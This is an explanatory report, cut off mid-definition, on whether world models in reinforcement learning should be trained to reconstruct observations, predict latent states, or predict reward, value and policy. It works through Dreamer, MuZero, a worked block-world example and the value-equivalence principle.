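# Training World Models to Reconstruct Observations or to Learn a Latent State for Decisions

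## The parts of a world model and the three training targets

A world model learns to predict what will happen next from the present situation and an agent's proposed action. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to an early control system by Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which a controller had a separate module that predicted future inputs from past inputs and actions. David Ha and Schmidhuber brought the idea into deep learning in 2018, and researchers have since built world models for video games, robots and self-driving cars.

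Most world models compress camera images into a much smaller internal state and make their predictions from it. What the state contains depends on what it is trained to predict, and designers disagree about what that should be. Some train it to reproduce the images, some to predict only the quantities that a decision depends on, and others to predict its own future values. The choice affects how well the agent acts, what happens when its task changes, and how much of the environment an outside observer could read from the state.

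### The agent, the environment and the parts of the model

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from reward how to act. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) describes a loop between an agent, which chooses actions, and an environment, which is everything outside the agent. At each time step, the agent receives an observation through its sensors, usually an image. The agent takes an action, the environment changes, and a new observation arrives. Each step is scored by a single number, the reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy.

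Reward is given for a single step, while the value of a situation is the total reward the agent can expect from there on if it follows a given policy. Later rewards usually count for less, through a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so value is the expected sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. A situation with no immediate reward can still have a high value because a reward lies two steps ahead.

A single observation seldom gives the agent all the information it needs, a problem called partial observability. One frame does not show how fast a ball is moving or what is behind a door, and two situations that look identical can call for different actions. In the textbook solution, the agent keeps a probability distribution over all the situations it might be in and updates it with Bayes' rule after every action and observation. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) explains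 this method step by step. The method requires knowing how the environment works, so an agent without that knowledge has to learn a summary of its history instead.

A neural network called an encoder produces this summary. It turns the current observation, or the history of observations and actions, into a latent state, the vector that represents the current situation and from which the model makes its predictions. For one common type of image encoder, Murphy gives an input of 150,528 numbers (a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels) and an output of about 1,024. Zhu warns against confusing the latent state with the true state of the environment. The agent computes the latent state, while the true state evolves by the environment's own rules whether or not anyone models it, and the two need not match one to one.

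The dynamics model takes a latent state and an action and predicts the next latent state. Feeding each prediction back in with another action produces a sequence of predicted states, called a rollout. Errors in each prediction carry over into the next, so long rollouts drift away from anything the environment would do. Small additional networks may predict reward, value or a good action from each latent state. Some models also have a decoder, which turns a latent state back into an observation.

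A probe resembles a decoder but is used to test whether some quantity, such as the position of a block, can be read from the latent state. After training, a researcher freezes the latent state and fits the probe, a small network, to it. Unlike the decoder's errors, which change the encoder during training, the probe's errors change only the probe.

### What the model is for

An agent can use a world model in two main ways. One is to search at decision time. The agent encodes its latest observation, rolls out many candidate action sequences in the model, adds up the predicted rewards for each, and takes the first action of the best sequence. It repeats the search after each new observation. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, does this by growing a tree of possible moves.

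The alternative to search is to train a policy on imagined rollouts. Starting from situations the agent has actually encountered, the model generates trajectories under the current policy, a reward predictor scores them, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm uses them to improve the policy. The policy then picks actions directly. This approach does its computation in advance rather than at every decision, as search does. It also leaves the policy exposed to the model's errors, which Zhu expects to matter most on trajectories unlike the training data.

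How an agent uses its world model does not determine how that model is trained. PlaNet and its successor Dreamer both train their models to reconstruct images, but PlaNet uses its model to search for actions, while Dreamer uses its model to train a policy. Neither use requires decoded images as long as the policy and the reward predictor read the latent state, so Dreamer's decoder could be discarded after training. IRIS, another agent that learns in imagination, is an exception because its policy takes an image as input, so the model has to decode every imagined step. When decoded images are not needed, the case for training on reconstruction has to rest on what the decoder does to the latent state during training.

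### Which loss shapes the state

Dreamer and MuZero both encode observations into a latent state and roll that state forward, so sorting world models by whether they work in pixels or in a latent space would group the two together. They differ in the loss, the number that training drives down. In Dreamer, errors in the rebuilt image pass back through the decoder and adjust the encoder and the dynamics model. MuZero has no decoder, so errors in predicted reward, value and policy adjust its encoder instead.

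In this report, an observation-trained model is one whose latent state is shaped mainly by a loss on reconstructed or predicted observations, and a decision-trained model is one whose latent state is shaped only by losses on reward, value and policy. The third target is the future latent state. A latent-predicting model learns to predict what its own encoder will output at the next step, so it does not have to describe every pixel. But as Zhu points out, an encoder that returns the same constant for every input makes the prediction perfect and the state useless. This failure is called collapse, and every latent-predicting system needs a safeguard against it.

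World models often combine these training targets. Dreamer predicts reward as well as images. Murphy's table of losses shows that EfficientZero, a descendant of MuZero, adds latent prediction to MuZero's own three targets. TD-MPC, a robot-control method, predicts latent states, rewards and values. Its loss at each step is the squared distance between the predicted latent state and the encoder's output for the actual next observation, plus errors on the reward and value. *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026) trains one network on next observations, future latent states and values, each with its own weight. It puts a small adapter network in front of the latent prediction so that this loss does not act directly on the representation the other tasks share. Designers of such systems have to decide how much weight to give each target.

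*A Comprehensive Survey on World Models for Embodied AI* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) classifies models by the breadth of their intended use, which is easy to confuse with classifying them by training target. It separates "decision-coupled" models, which learn dynamics for one control task, from "general-purpose" models, which are meant to serve many. The survey lists Dreamer as decision-coupled, although it learns from images, and V-JEPA, which learns from video by predicting latent states, as general-purpose, so readers can infer little about a model's loss from its category.

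### Reconstructing a frame and predicting the next one

*Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two requirements within "training on observations". For reconstruction, the current observation must be recoverable from the current latent state. For next-observation prediction, the latent state and the action must together give the correct probabilities for the next observation.

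A latent state that is enough to reconstruct the current observation is not always enough to predict the next one, and the reverse is also true. To redraw a frame with a ball in it, the state needs the ball's position, but to predict the next frame it also needs the ball's speed, which a single frame does not show. The state must include a patch of television static for the model to redraw it, but that information does not help predict the next patch. Reconstruction guarantees prediction only when a single observation shows the environment's entire state. Ni and colleagues prove that, in this case, a latent state from which the observation can be recovered is also enough to predict the next observation, the reward and the next latent state, because no information has been lost.

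Dreamer and related models are trained to reconstruct observations. In the objective that Li and colleagues give for this family, each time step has two versions of the latent state. The dynamics model forecasts the state before the new frame arrives, and the encoder then uses the frame to produce a corrected state. The decoder rebuilds the frame from the corrected state, which already includes information from that frame. The objective trains prediction through a second term, a KL divergence (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are), which penalises the gap between the corrected state and the forecast.

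Together, the reconstruction and latent-prediction terms amount to next-observation prediction, at least in the ideal case. Ni and colleagues show that an encoder that satisfies both also predicts the next observation, because the next latent state can be predicted and then decoded. This is why Murphy can list Dreamer under observation prediction while Ni and colleagues list PlaNet's family under reconstruction, latent prediction and reward. The difference between the labels matters when a frame contains something that can't be predicted.

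### A block, a lamp and a screen

To count these demands in bits, suppose a robot pushes a block along a row of four cells. Its two actions, "push left" and "push right", each move the block one cell unless a wall is in the way. The reward is 1 at each step when the block is in the rightmost cell and 0 otherwise. The block's position takes 2 bits to describe, because there are four cells. The camera also shows a lamp that switches between on and off at every step (1 bit) and a screen of 100 black-or-white pixels that is redrawn at random at every step (100 bits).

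The lamp and the screen are both distractors, parts of the observation that have no bearing on the task. *Policy-shaped prediction* (2024) distinguishes these two kinds of distractor, separating those a model can learn to predict, such as the movement of one's own shadow, from noise that no amount of learning will predict.

| Training target | What the latent state has to hold | Bits | Loss that remains |
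|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct the current frame | block, lamp, screen | 103 | none |
| Predict the next frame | block, lamp | 3 | 100 bits per frame |
| Predict the next latent state, with collapse prevented | block and lamp, at best | up to 3 | none, if the screen stays out |
| Predict reward and value | block | 2 | none |

Exact reconstruction needs all 103 bits, nearly all of them noise. *Make the Pertinent Salient* (2024) describes this pressure in Dreamer, where the image loss pushes the encoder to keep everything in the picture, relevant or not. For the screen, the KL term counteracts that pressure. Storing one random pixel reduces reconstruction error by 1 bit, but it also adds 1 bit of divergence because the forecast could give that pixel only even odds. With equal weights the two cancel. Murphy's version of the Dreamer loss gives each term its own weight, and in the example those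 weights determine whether the encoder stores the screen. The forecast already predicts the lamp correctly, so storing it adds no divergence and reduces reconstruction error by 1 bit in every frame.

Predicting the next frame takes 3 bits. The block, lamp and action determine everything in the next frame except the screen, where the best forecast is fifty-fifty for each pixel. No model can therefore reduce the loss below 100 bits per frame, or below 25 if the loss is squared error and pixels are coded 0 and 1. This minimum loss does not by itself make the state include noise.

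Of the three targets, latent prediction does the least to determine what the state contains. A constant state satisfies it with 0 bits. So does a state that holds only the lamp, since the lamp's next position follows from its present one. A safeguard that forces the state to vary between inputs rules out the constant state. The state can then vary most easily with things the dynamics model can forecast, which are the block and the lamp, but the target doesn't guarantee that it will include the block. Zhu raises the same worry more generally, that a representation may keep whatever is easy to predict and drop what planning needs.

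Adding a reward loss forces the latent state to encode the block's position. Predicting the present reward takes 1 bit, which records whether the block is in the end cell. But that bit isn't enough to predict its own next value, which depends on whether the block is one cell away now. Predicting that in turn requires knowing whether the block is two cells away, and so on until all four cells are distinct. The combined target therefore needs 2 bits, and the latent state doesn't have to encode the lamp.

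Predicting value also requires the same 2 bits. With a discount factor of 0.9 and the best policy, the four cells are worth 7.29, 8.1, 9 and 10, so a state that predicts value has to distinguish them. Choosing the best action requires no bits, because "push right" is correct in every cell. Ni and colleagues prove an ordering that holds in any environment. A state sufficient for predicting observations and reward is also sufficient for predicting reward and its own future. A state sufficient for those is sufficient for the optimal values, and a state sufficient for the optimal values is sufficient for the optimal policy. Each of these implications can fail in reverse.

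They also show that a model with correct optimal values and correct latent predictions needs no separate reward loss, because the reward equals the value of the present state under the best action minus the discounted value of the next state. This gives 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1 in the end cell and 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0 one cell before it, which matches the example's rules.

All these figures are minimums. A decision-trained model of the block world needs only 2 bits, and if it keeps only those, no probe will recover the lamp. But its loss does not penalise a state that also encodes the lamp, and a real network has room for far more than 2 bits. Only experiments can show what a trained network retains.

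## The case for training on observations

An agent receives a new observation at every step, but it can go thousands of steps without a reward. Researchers who train world models on observations want the model to learn from all of those steps. PlaNet takes in colour images of 64 by 64 pixels, so it has to predict 12,288 numbers for each frame and only one for the reward. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) tested DreamerV3, the third version of Dreamer, on Minecraft episodes of up to 36,000 steps, with rewards only for progress through a sequence of 12 items. They also found that its performance across a wider set of tasks depended mainly on the reconstruction loss.

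Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019) make a fairly modest version of this argument in *Dream to Control*, the paper that introduced Dreamer. They accept that predicting reward should be enough to solve a control task if the dataset is large and diverse, but they expect training on observations to help when data is limited, especially when rewards are sparse. Their argument is therefore about how quickly a model learns a good latent state, and it does not settle what a good state has to contain.

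A second argument is that a model trained without reward is not tied to one task. *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018), which introduced PlaNet, suggests that learned dynamics could transfer to other tasks in the same environment. In the block world, suppose the designer later rewards the robot only for pushes it makes while the lamp is on. A model whose state contains both block and lamp needs only a new reward predictor, while one whose state contains only the block's position also needs a new encoder.

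Reconstruction also guards against collapse, because no decoder can rebuild different frames from a constant state. In *Dreamer-CDP*, Hauri and Zenke (2026) removed DreamerV3's reconstruction loss without replacing it. The score on Crafter, a lightweight game modelled on Minecraft, fell to 3.2%, against a published 14.5% for the full system. This shows that the rest of DreamerV3's loss could not make up for the missing decoder, though it doesn't prove that the state collapsed. Hauri and Zenke then recovered the lost performance with a different latent-prediction loss, so a decoder is not the only effective safeguard.

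Finally, people can check decoded predictions for errors. Given five frames and a list of actions, DreamerV3 can generate the next 45 frames of a maze or a walking robot, and an observer may notice a wall in the wrong place. However, the generated frames depend on the decoder as well as the state, and they may include things the policy ignores.

### From Ha and Schmidhuber to Dreamer

In the original *World Models* paper, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained the parts of their agent one after another. For a car-racing game, they recorded 10,000 episodes of random driving and trained an encoder and decoder to compress each frame into 32 numbers and rebuild it. They then trained a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, to predict a probability distribution over the next 32 numbers. Last, they trained the controller, which had just 867 parameters and was the only part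 of the agent that received the reward.

The controller averaged 906 points, above the 900 at which the game counts as solved. When Ha and Schmidhuber gave the controller the encoded frame without the recurrent memory, its average fell to 632, and the car wobbled and missed sharp corners. They attribute the difference to the memory's information about the future. They also trained a controller entirely within the model's predictions of a second game, based on Doom, in which the player dodges fireballs. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), that controller worked in the real game without further training.

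PlaNet trained the encoder, dynamics model and decoder together, so that forecasting errors could change what the encoder keeps. It also used the partly trained agent to collect new episodes as training continued, instead of relying on random actions, which may never reach some parts of an environment. Dreamer kept PlaNet's world model but replaced its search over actions with a policy trained on the model's predicted trajectories. Dreamer averaged 823 points over 20 control tasks, compared with 332 for PlaNet. Both systems learned by reconstructing images, so this gain came from how the agent used its model and is not evidence for reconstruction as a training target.

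### One step of DreamerV3

DreamerV3's latent state has two parts: a recurrent state h, which carries memory forward by a fixed calculation, and a stochastic state z, a random sample that adds information from the latest frame. PlaNet introduced this combination, called a recurrent state-space model. A model with only h cannot represent several possible futures, and a search can exploit its errors, while a model with only z has trouble retaining information over many steps. Hafner and colleagues found that PlaNet needed both parts to plan well.

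If x is the observation and a the action, each step t of training runs as follows.

1. The sequence model computes the new recurrent state from the previous state and action: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁).
2. The dynamics predictor forecasts the stochastic state before the frame arrives, as a distribution p(zₜ | hₜ).
3. The encoder sees the frame and gives a corrected distribution, q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ), from which the model samples zₜ.
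4. Three networks read hₜ and zₜ together. The decoder rebuilds the frame, the reward head predicts the reward, and the continuation head predicts whether the episode goes on.

Suppose the robot in the block world pushes the block right from the third cell. The recurrent state can carry the old position and the action, so the model can predict that the block will be in the fourth cell before the next frame arrives. The frame then confirms this prediction and adds the screen's new pattern, which the model could not have predicted. The decoder then draws the whole scene, and the reward head predicts 1.

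During policy training the model receives no frames, so it skips the encoder and samples z from the forecast. Each imagined rollout lasts 16 steps, and a value network estimates the rewards beyond that. If the continuation head predicts an ending, the calculation drops all later rewards. Without this head, the policy could collect imagined rewards after its character had died.

### Where the loss comes from

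The reconstruction and KL terms both follow from a single aim, which is to make the recorded frames as probable as possible under the model, given the actions. Write z for the whole latent state for the moment. The model assigns a probability to each change of state and to each frame given the state, so the probability of a recording is a sum over every sequence of states that could have produced it:

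ln p(x₁,…,x_T | a) = ln ∫ ∏ₜ p(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) p(xₜ | zₜ) dz₁…dz_T

With neural networks, nobody can compute this integral directly. The encoder makes the problem manageable by proposing states that fit the frames. Multiplying and dividing by the encoder's probability q turns the integral into an average over those proposals. The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so moving the logarithm inside gives a lower bound:

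ln p(x₁,…,x_T | a) ≥ Σₜ E[ln p(xₜ | zₜ)] − Σₜ E[KL(q(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, xₜ) ‖ p(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁))]

The first sum measures how well the decoder reconstructs each frame from the corrected state. If the decoder outputs the mean of a normal distribution with a variance of 1 for each pixel, this term equals minus half the squared pixel error, plus a constant. The second sum is the KL divergence between the corrected state and the forecast. Raising the bound therefore means lowering the reconstruction error and the KL divergence together. The loss also includes terms for reward and continuation, which the model is likewise trained to make probable.

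In practice, the KL term can shrink in two ways. The forecast can move towards the encoder's state, or the encoder's state can move towards the forecast by becoming vaguer. The designers of DreamerV2 wanted mostly the first and gave it more weight. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) reports that this did better than the ordinary KL term on 44 Atari games, worse on 6 and equally well on 5. DreamerV3 uses two separate terms for the same purpose:

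L = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 L_rep

L_pred = −ln p(xₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(rₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(cₜ | hₜ, zₜ)

L_dyn = max(1, KL[sg(q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ)) ‖ p(zₜ | hₜ)])

L_rep = max(1, KL[q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ) ‖ sg(p(zₜ | hₜ))])

Here r is the reward, c records whether the episode continues, and sg (stop-gradient) means that the quantity in brackets is treated as fixed. The two KL terms always have the same value, but L_dyn trains the forecast to match the encoder, while L_rep trains the encoder to produce states that are easier to forecast. The floor switches both terms off when the divergence falls below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits). Without it, training could keep pushing towards a state that is trivial to predict but contains too little information about the input.

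With these changes, DreamerV3 no longer maximises the likelihood bound exactly. In the block world, storing a random pixel of the screen gave no net gain when the terms had equal weight. In DreamerV3, storing that pixel still reduces the reconstruction error by 1 bit, but the only KL term that acts on the encoder adds just 0.1 bit to the loss. Training on this loss would therefore push the encoder to store as much of the screen as it had room for.

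Earlier world models needed a strong penalty in 3D scenes with a lot of unneeded detail and a weak one in games where a single pixel might matter. Hafner and colleagues combined the small weight on the penalty with the floor so that DreamerV3 could use the same settings on more than 150 tasks.

### Decoding the forecast instead

A designer can also have the decoder draw the next frame from the forecast, before the encoder processes that frame, so that the model literally predicts the next observation. *From Observations to Events* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a world model with this arrangement. Image errors train its forecast directly, whereas in Dreamer the KL term alone trains the forecast of z. Extending the method to several steps ahead means drawing an image for every forecast, which PlaNet's designers thought took too much computation.

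The two decoders handle random outcomes differently. If the next frame shows a coin that has just landed, Dreamer's decoder can reconstruct a sharp head or tail because its latent state includes information from that frame. A decoder that works from the forecast must predict the image without that information, and the prediction that minimizes expected squared error is an average of the two faces.

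Peng and colleagues use the example of a coin flip to argue that predicting raw observations is ill-posed in a random environment. Their model keeps the observation loss but also learns to predict where the image will change abruptly. Another remedy is to have the model sample one possible next frame, as video generators do.

### Generating video in a frozen latent space

In many newer systems, designers first train an autoencoder (an encoder and decoder trained together to rebuild their input) to compress frames, then freeze it and train a large video generator to predict its codes. Ha and Schmidhuber used the same order with much smaller networks. Freezing the encoder removes the risk of collapse in the second stage, because the generator cannot change its targets to make them easier to predict. Although the generator predicts latent codes, the reconstruction loss alone has already determined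 what those codes contain.

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) used this design for Dreamer 4 in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*. They argue that earlier Dreamer models were fast and accurate in narrow environments but lacked the capacity for complex ones. Dreamer 4's autoencoder has 400 million parameters and its dynamics model has 1.6 billion. During training, the researchers hide a random share of each image's patches, up to 90%, and the autoencoder has to fill them in. Its loss combines squared pixel error with a measure of perceptual similarity. They found that hiding patches made the generated videos more spatially consistent.

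The dynamics model learns by removing noise. The researchers mix the code of a real frame, z₁, with random noise, z₀, giving (1 − τ)z₀ + τz₁, where τ runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the clean code. The model has to recover z₁ from this mixture, the earlier codes and the actions. To generate a new frame, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise in stages. Different starting noise can lead to different futures, so the model does not have to blend them.

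This kind of generator is usually too slow to train an agent in. The starting version of Dreamer 4's model needed 64 passes per frame and produced 0.8 frames per second on one GPU. Cutting the passes to four made it faster but raised its video error score from 306 to 875. Dreamer 4 also trains the model to take large steps by having each one match the result of two smaller steps. That lowered the score to 329 with four passes. Measuring errors on the clean code, together with later changes to the training and the network, lowered it to 57. The finished model runs at 21 frames per second, slightly faster than Minecraft.

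After this pretraining, the researchers add inputs that specify a task and train the model to predict actions and rewards while it continues to predict video. Information flows from the rest of the network to these inputs but not back, so the chosen task can affect the predicted world only through the agent's actions. Errors in predicting actions and rewards also update the shared network at this stage, so it doesn't learn from video alone. In the last phase, the researchers freeze the network and use reinforcement learning on imagined rollouts to improve only the policy and value heads.

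### Diamonds without playing

Dreamer 4 learned to play Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without acting in the game during training. An experienced player needs about 20 minutes, or roughly 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to find a diamond. The researchers tested the agent in 1,000 one-hour episodes, each in a new random world. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and obtained a diamond in 0.7%. No earlier agent had obtained a diamond after training only on recorded data.

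The Dreamer 4 comparison agents give some support to the idea that predicting video teaches a model what it needs for decisions. Of two agents that copied human actions, the one using Dreamer 4's pretrained network did better, before any training in imagination, than the one using Gemma 3, which had learned from far more text and images. But Dreamer 4's network had also learned from all the Minecraft footage, while the Gemma agent saw only the clips used for copying. None of the comparison agents used a world model trained on latent prediction, or on reward and value alone, so the result provides little evidence about which target is best.

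A further experiment tested more directly how much a model can learn without action labels. The researchers trained the model on all the video but supplied the matching actions for only 100 hours of it. They measured how much better it predicted the effects of actions than a model given none. It achieved 85% of the improvement gained from having every action on one measure of image similarity, and 100% on another. When they supplied actions only for Minecraft's ordinary landscape, the model still achieved 76% and 80% on the same two measures in two other game worlds with different scenery and materials. These results suggest that a model could learn much of what it needs from video without action labels, which is far more plentiful than video with them.

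People can also play inside Dreamer 4. Starting from a single frame, a human player attempted 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, while the model generated everything on the screen. The player completed 14 tasks in Dreamer 4, compared with 5 in the larger version of Oasis, an earlier Minecraft simulator. After the player placed a few blocks, Oasis tended to fill in large structures that the player never built.

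Dreamer 4 can draw on only the last 9.6 seconds of gameplay, and items in the inventory sometimes blur or change. Hafner and colleagues describe it as far from a full copy of the game.

Other generators cover a much wider range of scenes. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 (2025) can generate many kinds of worlds that a user can move through, but its controls are limited to the camera and one general "interact" button, so Hafner and colleagues could not test it on their Minecraft tasks. Li and colleagues list Cosmos 3 (2026), one of Nvidia's video models, as a general-purpose transformer that handles images, actions, depth and language and has been tested on a physical robot. These models serve as simulators for many purposes, so their image quality matters more than it does for Dreamer.

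### Pixel prediction for robots

Robotics researchers disagree about whether training world models to reconstruct observations will last. Majumdar (2026), in *Should we predict pixels for world models in robotics?*, expects video models to dominate the field for the next two or three years. He favoured latent prediction until he used Veo, Google's video generator, to test robot policies.

Part of his case is that predicting the next frames is a well-defined task, whereas training a model to predict "whatever is predictable" risks collapse. Researchers also have standard scores for generated video. A latent-predicting model's loss doesn't necessarily track how useful the model is, although he sees promising signs in recent work. Standard scores help less than they seem to, because a video can look right and still break the laws of physics, so Li and colleagues call for measures of physical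 consistency.

His other technical arguments depend on the model producing images. A robot policy that takes camera images as input needs a simulator that produces them, unless its designers rebuild it to take the simulator's latent state instead. With a video model, researchers can edit a starting photograph, for example by adding an unfamiliar object, and see how the policy performs. They can also generate several videos and have a vision-language model discard the unrealistic ones. These are strong reasons to use a video model for testing policies, but weaker reasons to use one for an agent that plans or learns in latent space, as Dreamer does.

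Majumdar considers the commercial argument the most important. The film and social media industries will pay for better video models whatever roboticists do, and robotics has often benefited from technology built for other markets, such as depth cameras made for games.

He concedes that video models for robots still make objects duplicate, vanish or change shape, and that they struggle to stay convincing beyond 20 to 30 seconds. Predicting every moving leaf seems unnecessary to him, and he thinks it would be extremely hard over minutes or hours. He would bet on joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), a family of models that predict latent representations, becoming a critical part of world models for robots within about five years. He doesn't expect them to replace video models outright, partly because policy testing will still need images and because a single model can train on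 both targets.

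## The case for training on reward, value and policy alone

The argument for decision-trained models is that a world model has limited capacity and an agent uses it only to choose actions. The model should therefore be accurate where a choice depends on it, while errors elsewhere are acceptable. Image loss doesn't weight errors by their effect on decisions, and an object that decides the outcome may cover only a few pixels. As Yue, Kang and colleagues (2022) note in *Value-Consistent Representation Learning for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, two states can look alike and still lead to very different returns.

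*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example in which the standard way of fitting a model leads to the wrong action. The environment has three states, and the agent earns a reward of 1 whenever it arrives in state 1. It always returns immediately to state 1 from states 2 and 3, so its choice between actions a and b matters only in state 1. The model can't represent the true transition probabilities because it must give states 1 and 3 the same probability for each action.

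| | Action a: chance of reaching states 1, 2, 3 | Action b: chance of reaching states 1, 2, 3 | Action that looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 0.6, 0.4, 0.0 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | a |
| Model fitted to transitions | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | b |
| Model fitted to value | 0.5, 0.0, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | a |

Action a is better because it is more likely to keep the agent in state 1. An agent that always takes a earns a reward on about 71% of steps, compared with 62.5% for b. The first model is fitted by maximum likelihood, which picks the probabilities that best explain the recorded transitions. For action a, it gives the exact probability of reaching state 2 but splits the remainder evenly among the other states, which makes a look worse than b. The second model is fitted only to match the probability of reaching state 1. It gets as close to 0.6 as its form allows and leads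 to the correct choice of a, although its probabilities for the other states are wrong.

This idea is older than MuZero. In value-aware model learning, Farahmand and colleagues trained a model so that its value updates stayed accurate even for the worst case in a family of value functions. The Predictron learned an abstract, action-free model for predicting value, and Value Prediction Networks added actions and a simple lookahead search.

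### How MuZero learns its model

AlphaZero, DeepMind's earlier program for board games, searched through possible moves using a perfect simulator of the rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced the simulator with three networks:

s₀ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)

rₖ, sₖ = g(sₖ₋₁, aₖ)

pₖ, vₖ = f(sₖ)

The encoder h produces the first latent state from the last 32 frames and the actions that led to them in Atari games, and from the last eight board positions in Go. At each step, the dynamics model g predicts the reward and the next latent state. The function f predicts the value v and the policy p, which gives a probability for each action. MuZero's g always gives the same result for the same inputs, so it cannot sample several possible futures, whereas Dreamer can sample them from its stochastic state.

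During training, h encodes the observations up to some moment in a recorded game. The model then applies g five times, using the actions that the agent actually took. It receives no further frames, whereas Dreamer's encoder corrects the latent state at every step. The loss adds up the errors over the whole sequence:

lₜ(θ) = Σₖ₌₀ᴷ [lʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rₖ) + lᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vₖ) + lᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pₖ)] + c‖θ‖²

Here K is 5, and u, z and π are the targets for reward, value and policy. The last term penalizes large network weights θ. An error at the fifth step passes back through all five applications of g to the encoder, so the encoder learns to keep information that helps predict reward, value and policy several steps ahead.

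The reward target u is simply the reward that the agent received. The policy target π comes from the tree search that the agent ran at that moment, and equals the share of its visits that the search gave to each action. In board games the value target z is the final result, counted as −1, 0 or 1. Atari games are too long for that, so the target adds up the next ten rewards and then relies on the search's own estimate, ν, of the value from there on:

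zₜ = uₜ₊₁ + γuₜ₊₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹uₜ₊ₙ + γⁿνₜ₊ₙ, with n = 10

The policy target and part of the Atari value target therefore depend on a search that uses the model being trained, so these targets can be poor early in training. Yue and colleagues met a similar problem in their method, which trains a dynamics model so that a predicted state gives the same action values as the real one. They judged that early value estimates were too inaccurate to train the model well on their own, so they added a latent-prediction loss to stabilise training.

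The loss doesn't require the latent state to reconstruct observations or match the environment's true state, so the agent can learn whatever internal rules make its planning most accurate. Schrittwieser and colleagues present this as an advantage.

### How the search uses the model

The search grows a tree whose root is s₀. Each branch is an action, and every other node is a latent state predicted by g. For each branch, the search records its visit count N, the average value Q of what follows it, and the probability P that f assigned to the action. Each simulation has three stages.

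1. Starting at the root, the search repeatedly follows the branch with the highest Q + cP√(ΣN)/(1 + N), where ΣN counts the visits to all branches from that node and c stays close to 1.25 in searches of this size. The first term favours actions that have led to high values. The second favours actions that the policy network rates highly and the search has seldom tried.
2. On reaching an untried branch, the search calls g once to get a reward and a new latent state, and f once to get that state's policy and value.
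3. It adds the discounted rewards along the path to the discounted value at the end, and uses the total to update Q and N for every branch on the path.

MuZero runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari, then picks an action according to the visit counts. Those counts later become the policy target, so the prediction function f learns to give higher probability to the moves that the search would have chosen. Improving f also improves later searches, because they use its predictions.

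MuZero searches without using the game's rules, except at the root, where it can check moves against the real game and remove illegal ones. The search can continue past the end of a game, because the network learns in training to keep predicting the same value there.

### MuZero's results in 2019

MuZero matched AlphaZero, which was already superhuman, at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go, while using a smaller network at each step of the search. On 57 Atari games, MuZero's median score was 2,041%, on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human tester. The previous best agent, R2D2, had no world model and reached 1,921% after nearly twice as many frames. MuZero outscored it on 42 of the games. A second version, MuZero Reanalyze, repeated its searches on old recordings to get more up-to-date training targets. Its median score was 731% after 200 million frames, compared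 with 431% for the best earlier agent trained on that much data.

Schrittwieser and colleagues also varied the length of the search. MuZero had trained on Go with about 0.1 seconds of search per move. When they allowed up to 10 seconds, it still matched AlphaZero, whose simulator makes no errors. Longer searches helped much less in Atari, where the gains stopped at around 100 simulations. The researchers suggest that the learned model was less accurate in Atari.

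These results showed that an agent could plan at the highest level without predicting observations, but they are weak evidence that leaving out this prediction helped. Neither R2D2 nor AlphaZero learned a world model, so comparing MuZero with them doesn't test the effect of predicting observations. MuZero beat SimPLe, which predicts pixels, on every game for which SimPLe had a score, but SimPLe was designed to learn from very little play. The closest thing to a controlled test used one game, Ms. Pacman. The researchers kept the network and amount of training the same, but removed the search and trained on an ordinary value-learning loss. This version learned more slowly and finished with a much lower score. The test supports learning from search, but it doesn't show how MuZero would have done with an image loss added.

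MuZero scored 0 on Montezuma's Revenge and 0.4 on Venture, where the human scores were 4,753 and 1,188. Rewards are rare in both games. An agent that never finds a reward has only zeros to predict, and even a constant latent state can predict those. Researchers who train on observations would expect this kind of failure. However, R2D2 also learns from reward alone, and it scored 2,061 and 1,971 on the two games, so MuZero's exploration is probably part of the cause.

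### Value equivalence

Schrittwieser and colleagues describe a value-equivalent model informally, as one in which a trajectory earns the same total reward as it would in the real environment. Grimm and colleagues gave the idea a precise definition in 2020. It relies on the Bellman update, the basic step that many planning methods repeat:

T_π[v](s) = E[r(s, A) + γv(S′)]

Here A is the action that policy π picks in state s, and S′ is the state that follows. The function v can assign any number to each state, as a guess at that state's value. The update replaces each guess with one step of expected reward plus the discounted guess for the next state. With repetition, any starting guess converges to the policy's true value function, v_π.

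A model has its own rewards and transition probabilities, so it gives its own version of the update. Call this M_π. The model is value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies Π and a set of functions V, if

M_π v = T_π v for every π in Π and every v in V.

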